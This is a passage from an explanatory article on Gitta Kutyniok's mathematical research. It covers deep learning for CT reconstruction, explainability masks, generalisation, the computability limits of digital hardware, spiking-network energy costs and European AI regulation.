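| Filtered backprojection, the standard direct method | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Total variation, which favours few brightness changes | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Shearlets alone | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Earlier network by Gu and Ye | not tested | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| PhantomNet correcting the backprojected image | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
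| PhantomNet correcting that image's shearlet coefficients | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Learning the Invisible | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The combined method roughly halved the error of its best rival in the two harder tests. The last two rows are the most informative to compare because both methods use the same network on shearlet coefficients. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the network a better starting image and leaving the visible part unchanged. On the ellipses, the combined method's structural similarity score was only slightly higher, at 0.96 against 0.95 for total variation, which suits such simple shapes.

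They also applied the networks trained on patients to real measurements of a lotus root. With 60° missing, the combined method recovered the root's outer shape almost perfectly, while the other networks left strong artefacts. This is good evidence that the method works on unfamiliar objects, but it rests on a visual comparison of one object. The abdominal figures also come from a single patient.

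Bubba and colleagues call the method reliable because the network supplies only what the measurements cannot, which limits where it can introduce errors. But the network still guesses the invisible edges based on other images. One of those edges may be the important one for a doctor, and no measurement from the same scan could correct a wrong guess.

### Equations with many parameters

Kutyniok also applied expressivity theory to partial differential equations, which describe processes such as the flow of heat. Engineers often need to solve the same equation many times with different parameters, for example to model different materials. The computation needed to cover all combinations can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Ten values for each of 91 parameters would give 10⁹¹ combinations.

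Kutyniok, Petersen, Mones Raslan and Reinhold Schneider proved that a neural network can approximate the map from parameters to solutions to any desired accuracy, with a size that grows only polynomially. Like the theorem on shearlets, the proof shows only that such a network exists. To see whether training could find one, the group and Moritz Geist trained an 11-layer network on 20,000 random parameter choices for a diffusion equation. Kutyniok reported in a 2020 lecture that performance did not suffer from the curse of dimensionality, even with 91 parameters. But in her 2022 survey she described a theoretical analysis of training and generalisation for this problem as out of reach.

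### Explaining a network's decision

Explainability was the question furthest from Kutyniok's earlier work. She told Computer Vision News (2023) that at first it seemed impossible to treat mathematically, partly because it is unclear what an explanation is. In 2019, her group proposed an approach that borrows from the theory of data compression, where one accepts some distortion in return for a smaller file.

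Suppose that a network Φ has classified an image x. A mask s marks each pixel with 1 (keep) or 0 (replace). Random values v take the place of the pixels marked 0, and the network classifies the altered image. A rate-distortion explanation is the mask that changes the output least on average, while keeping at most ℓ pixels:

minimise the average over v of d(Φ(x), Φ(x⊙s + v⊙(1 − s)))

Here d measures the change in the output and ⊙ denotes pixelwise multiplication. The remaining pixels are enough to approximately preserve the decision. Finding the best mask would take too long, so in practice the mask can take any values between 0 and 1, and a penalty on its ℓ₁ norm keeps it sparse.

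Masks of this kind tend to produce scattered pixels that are hard to read. CartoonX, a version from 2022, instead applies the mask to the image's wavelet coefficients, so the explanation looks like a simplified picture made of smooth patches and a few edges. Kutyniok's survey shows how CartoonX can reveal what a network responded to when it misclassified an image. In the group's tests, CartoonX preserved the network's output better than competing methods while keeping fewer coefficients.

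A mask can also create edges that were never in the image, and a network may respond to those. Other methods prevent this by forcing the mask to be smooth, but a smooth mask cannot separate fine details. The group's next version, ShearletX, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, instead requires the explanation to be sparse in shearlets. The paper also defined these artificial edges mathematically, so researchers could count them and compare methods.

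Critics of such relevance maps doubt that they show how a network works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones barely changed some popular maps. This objection applies less to rate-distortion explanations because they test the effect of each mask on the network's output. However, their results depend on the values that fill the masked areas, and an image that is half noise may be unlike anything in the training data. Even a perfect mask identifies only which parts of the image suffice for the decision and does not explain how the network uses them.

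### Why large networks generalise

In early 2021 Kutyniok obtained funding for her current DFG Priority Programme, number 2298. It brings together mathematicians, computer scientists and statisticians from all over Germany. She told LMU that she wanted it to build a community as well as pool research.

Of the programme's themes, generalisation is perhaps the least understood. In classical theory, the gap between a network's performance on m training examples and on new data is at most about

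√((V + log(1/δ)) / m)

with probability 1 − δ. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many points networks of the chosen design can label in every possible way. For very large networks V is so big that the bound is useless unless m is enormous. Yet such networks often do well on new data. As a network grows, its error on new data typically falls, rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again.

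In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) link this to another weakness of neural networks, which can misread a traffic sign because of a few stickers. They measure a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest point at which the classification changes. They prove that a classifier that fits n examples with only about n parameters must be unstable, so high stability requires many more parameters than examples. Size alone does not guarantee stability, but the result gives a reason why networks that seem oversized can be worth using.

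*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, by Maria Matveev, Kutyniok and three colleagues, examines which of the many weight settings that fit the same data gradient descent tends to reach during training. Small training steps favour small weights, while large steps favour flat solutions, where slight changes to the weights hardly affect the error. Researchers have proposed each preference as the reason networks generalise. Matveev and colleagues found in experiments that the step size controls a trade-off between the two, and proved for a very simple type of network that neither alone gives the lowest error on new data. MCML's *Research Group Gitta Kutyniok* lists the paper for ICML 2026, one of the field's main conferences.

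A third paper from 2026 connects generalisation with expressivity, the topic Kutyniok began with. *Graph Representational Learning: When Does More Expressivity Hurt Generalization?* concerns networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. According to bounds the group derived, a more expressive network can do worse on new graphs unless it has more training data or the new graphs closely resemble the training graphs.

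## What has Kutyniok worked on and argued for since moving to Munich?

All the networks described so far ran on digital computers, which store each number with finitely many digits, but the quantities these networks process, such as the density of body tissue, often vary continuously. In Munich, Kutyniok began to study whether this mismatch limits what a neural network can reliably do. She worked mainly with Holger Boche, an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich, and Adalbert Fono, a mathematician at LMU. She concluded from their results that reliable AI may need a different kind of computer, and has argued this in lectures and articles.

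### Computing with real numbers

The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, an idealised device that follows fixed rules and never runs out of time or memory. It can never finish writing out the digits of π, but it can produce as many as anyone asks for. A real number x is computable if some algorithm takes any whole number k and returns a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of x. π, e and √2 are computable. Most real numbers are not, because there are only as many algorithms as whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than that.

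A function is computable if an algorithm can turn better and better approximations of the input into better and better approximations of the output, with a guaranteed error bound each time. Addition, square roots and the ReLU are computable, but deciding whether two numbers are equal is not. An algorithm that compares their digits will eventually find a difference if there is one, but if the numbers are equal, it can never rule out a difference further along.

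### A tie that no algorithm can break

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, applied these definitions to inverse problems with fewer measurements than unknowns. They studied basis pursuit, a version of the ℓ₁ method from compressed sensing that allows for noise:

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε

The solution map takes a matrix A and measurements y to a solution x, or to one of the solutions if several are equally good. Boche and colleagues proved that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4, no computable function stays within a distance of 1/4 of this map on all inputs. This holds for every choice among equally good solutions, even if A and y are limited in size. For the lasso, which replaces the constraint with a penalty, they proved the same with a distance of 1/8.

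An example with one measurement and two unknowns shows the difficulty. Let y = 1 and ε = 0.1. If A = (1.001, 1), the best solution uses only the first unknown and is about (0.899, 0). If A = (1, 1.001), it is about (0, 0.899). The two matrices are almost identical, but their solutions are 1.27 apart, and they stay about that far apart even if 0.001 is replaced by a billionth. At A = (1, 1), every mixture of the two solutions is equally good.

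The proof links this jump to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can solve. For any program, the matrix used is the tied one, with 2^(−q) added to one entry if the program stops after q steps. That entry is computable, because running the program for k steps determines it to within 2^(−k). The solution picked at the tie cannot be close to both of the one-sided solutions, so there is always an entry whose increase moves the solution a long way. An algorithm that approximated the solution well enough would show whether it had moved, and therefore whether the program stops, so no such algorithm can exist.

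Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen had already found similar limits, and Boche and colleagues adapted their methods. The earlier result is stronger in one respect, since it covers algorithms that may return anything close to any valid solution, while Boche and colleagues consider only approximations to one fixed choice of solution. They add a proof that the failure occurs even under the weakest common definition of a computable function, so it also occurs under stricter definitions.

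### What the theorem means for a network

Running a trained ReLU network is computable, but no training algorithm can take an arbitrary matrix with its training examples and produce a network of any requested accuracy. The theorem also rules out a universal stopping rule for methods that improve an image step by step. The images may converge to the right one, but no algorithm can always tell when the error has fallen below a given bound. A network's output may therefore be very accurate without anyone being able to guarantee it.

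The theorem concerns a single algorithm that must work for every matrix of a given size. In the proof, the measurement never changes and only the matrix varies. A CT scanner has a fixed geometry that its makers know in advance, so the theorem does not exclude a network with guarantees for one particular scanner. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed problem may be easier and that the barrier may be unrelated to the instability of today's networks.

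### Does rounding remove the problem?

In practice, computers never receive numbers with infinitely many digits. A pixel usually has one of 256 brightness values, and a scanner delivers rounded readings. An algorithm can compare fractions exactly, so it could resolve the tie in the example above. In 2022, Boche and colleagues replied that numbers such as π and √2 appear during a calculation even if the inputs are fractions. This is a good reason to study real numbers, but it does not show that rounded inputs cause failures.

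Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller answer in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, which appeared in a journal in June 2025. They proved that a classifier, which assigns each input to a class, is not computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close together. An algorithm can separate the numbers between 0 and 1 from those between 2 and 3 by checking whether the input is above or below 1.5. Adding a third class for all other numbers makes the task non-computable, because the classes now touch.

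They also considered whether a system could recognise its own mistakes and ask a human for help. If a classifier on a continuous domain is non-computable in this way, no algorithm can correctly separate all its right answers from its wrong ones. Partial warnings are still possible, and Kutyniok's group works on them. MCML lists GradPCA, a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, among the group's 2026 conference papers.

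Rounding, or quantization, changes the result. If the inputs are bounded, rounding leaves finitely many of them, and an algorithm can store the right class for each in a table, so every classifier on such a set is computable. But the table may be impractically large. For greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness values, it would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries. Boche and colleagues also proved that, if all weights and data are whole numbers, an algorithm can find a network that matches its training examples exactly. They admit that a gap remains between such algorithms and practical ones.

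The objection therefore holds for problems that are digital from the start. For a continuous problem, rounding is an approximation, and someone must check that it has not changed the answer too much. Boche and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this check for every input if the original problem is not computable. The obstacle is then in the rounding instead of the calculation, but this is still a worst-case result. It does not establish how often real scans or photographs come close to a tie. Near a tie, measurement error alone can change the answer, and a better computer could not recover the lost information.

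### Analog, neuromorphic and quantum computers

In *Inverse Problems Are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok proved that Blum–Shub–Smale machines can compute the solution maps of inverse problems. Blum, Shub and Smale proposed this theoretical computer in 1989. It treats each real number as a single exact object. It can compare two real numbers in one step, which a Turing machine cannot do in general.

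They regard the model as a suitable way to study analog hardware, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. They are particularly interested in neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain and may combine analog and digital parts. But voltages are noisy and have limited precision, unlike numbers in the model. Boche and colleagues point out that the barrier also returns on Blum–Shub–Smale machines if the inputs are only approximations, as all measured inputs are. Without an accepted mathematical model of analog computing, it is not yet clear what real chips could guarantee.

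Kutyniok has also named quantum computers as a possible way round the limit. They are a poor candidate, because a Turing machine can simulate a standard quantum computer. A quantum computer may do some calculations far faster, but it cannot compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. The proofs show that the limit applies to Turing machines but not to an idealised exact machine, and it remains unproven that a physical device could deliver the missing guarantees.

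### Spiking networks and gAIn

Neuromorphic chips have a second attraction, which is easier to test: they might use less energy. Many of them run spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. Each unit has an internal state u, called its membrane potential, which changes from one time step to the next:

u(t) = βu(t − 1) + weighted incoming pulses + b − θs(t − 1)

The factor β, between 0 and 1, lets the potential leak away, and b is a constant. When u reaches the threshold θ, the unit sends a pulse (s = 1), and the last term then lowers the potential. Otherwise s = 0 and the unit sends nothing, which can save energy.

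In March 2026 Fono, Boche, Kutyniok and three colleagues published a survey in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* on the mathematics of spiking networks and their strengths, challenges and potential as a computing paradigm. One of the three was Philipp Petersen, who had worked with Kutyniok on the theorem about networks and shearlets. The science ministries of Bavaria and Saxony support her research on new hardware through the gAIn project ("Next Generation AI Computing").

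gAIn also supported a preprint from August 2026 that compares the energy demand of spiking and ordinary networks. Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, object to comparisons that give both networks the same size, because networks of equal size may differ in what they can represent. They measure expressivity by the number of regions into which a network can divide its inputs. An ordinary network with L hidden layers of w units has at most 2^(Lw) regions, and a spiking network that runs for T time steps has at most 2^(Tw). Extra layers do not raise the limit for the spiking network, because only its first layer divides the continuous inputs.

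They estimate energy by counting operations, taking the energy of one 32-bit addition as the unit. A multiplication uses 4 units and a memory access 5. Including the necessary memory accesses, a multiply-and-add step uses 25 units and the simple addition in a spiking network uses 16, so avoiding multiplication saves only about a third. Silent neurons save more, but the spiking network has to repeat its calculation at every time step.

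The next table applies their formulas to their default values: 100 time steps with one input number each, 100 outputs, hidden layers of 15 units, and half of the spiking units silent at any time. The last column shows an ordinary network deep enough to have the same maximum number of regions as the spiking one.

| | Spiking network | Ordinary network, 5 hidden layers | Ordinary network, 100 hidden layers |
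|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated energy | 1,453,000 | 101,000 | 674,000 |
| Capacity (base-2 logarithm of the maximum number of regions) | 1,500 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Energy per unit of capacity | 970 | 1,350 | 450 |

The spiking network uses about 14 times as much energy as the five-layer network. It uses less energy per unit of theoretical capacity only because that capacity is 20 times as large. It uses more energy than the network of equal capacity, although by the same formulas it would use less if the layers had more than about 33 units.

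According to the introduction, spiking networks have the advantage only in specific regimes. The introduction is a better guide than the abstract, which suggests that this restriction applies to ordinary networks. The thresholds are mathematically exact, but they depend on a simplified cost model and on capacities that real networks may not reach. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested this on ten randomly initialised networks and found that, as the layers grew wider, ordinary networks gained regions much faster than spiking ones, even where the theoretical limits were equal. They did not measure any chip's energy use.

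### Transparency as a legal requirement

Kutyniok also connects computability with the law. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, start from demands in the European Union's AI Act and similar guidelines. Their paper, which a journal published in June 2025, distinguishes three principles:

- Algorithmic transparency means that legislators, operators, users and others affected can see the factors that determine a decision.
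- Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible for harm caused by a faulty decision.
- The right to explanation entitles a person to know all the relevant factors behind a decision and how they applied in that case.

They treat transparency as the basis of the other two and propose computability as a mathematical test for it. They argue that if no algorithm can solve a problem with guaranteed accuracy on a given type of computer, a fully trustworthy solution is impossible on that type of computer. Developers could then narrow the problem, accept the risk or change the hardware.

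The test covers only part of the legal term's meaning. A trained ReLU network is a computable function, yet the reasons for its outputs can be completely obscure. Boche and colleagues describe computability mainly as a guarantee of integrity, meaning that the machine does not distort the intended calculation. They also concede that human judgement would probably fail their test, and that self-driving cars could win acceptance without passing it if they reduced accidents. Liability after a crash would still be a problem.

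In January 2024 they argued for new hardware partly because they saw signs that progress in deep learning might slow or even halt for lack of data and energy. That argument has become less convincing. The evaluator METR (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks models can complete, largely in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

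### Reliability, energy and Europe

In April 2025, Kutyniok set out her position for a wider audience in a *Harvard Data Science Review* column, *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?* The risks she names are accidents involving robots and self-driving cars, attacks on AI systems in places such as hospitals, privacy violations, opaque decisions and bias. She mentions the call by Elon Musk and others to pause AI development as a sign of growing public concern, but does not take a position on it.

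In a manuscript dated February 2024, Kutyniok argues that AI can be made reliable only through a deep mathematical understanding of its training and decisions. She wants error bounds like those in other areas of engineering. She also wants regulators to define terms such as the "right to explanation" mathematically, so that companies cannot interpret them to suit their economic interests. Mathematical definitions are a sensible demand where a law requires automated checks, but mathematics cannot decide which explanation a patient or a rejected applicant deserves.

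The same manuscript links the limits of digital hardware to the instability of neural networks more readily than the 2022 paper did. Kutyniok suggests that non-computability could help explain the instability, and that truly reliable AI might need analog hardware. She also thinks neuromorphic computing will become necessary because of the energy used in training. The title of her August 2024 keynote in Barcelona, *Reliable AI: From Legal Requirements to Neuromorphic Computing*, reflects the same argument, which also appears, from the AI Act to new computers, in a lecture abstract from FORTH, a Greek research foundation.

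In *AI made in Europe*, an 8 April 2025 interview with the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), Kutyniok advised Europe to concentrate on specialised, efficient models with high-quality training data instead of competing in every area. She favoured open-source models because they reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and suggested certifying them to limit misuse and help them comply with the AI Act. For teaching, she liked models that run on a user's own computer because they cost less and are easier to adapt to European languages.

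Kutyniok criticised how little is disclosed about non-European models' training data and where user data goes, and she proposed an international agreement on data privacy for AI. She thought Europe had perhaps been "somewhat too hasty" in regulating a technology whose direction nobody could predict, but she also saw trustworthy AI as a possible selling point. Later, in August 2026, the European Commission gained the power under Europe's AI law to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month.

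She also said that Europe could not, for the moment, keep pace with the biggest American and Chinese models. That is still broadly true in December 2026, when the strongest public models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Mistral, the French company she praised for a model that runs on users' own computers, also released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, according to The Next Web.

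Kutyniok considers researchers to be Europe's advantage, and she gave the Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence as an example of how to attract more of them. She directs one of these schools, relAI, for LMU. It prepares graduate students to work on making AI reliable, and the DAAD funds it as part of an effort to bring talented people to Germany. relAI also supported her work on the 2022 and 2024 computability papers, which deal with the limits of digital computers.
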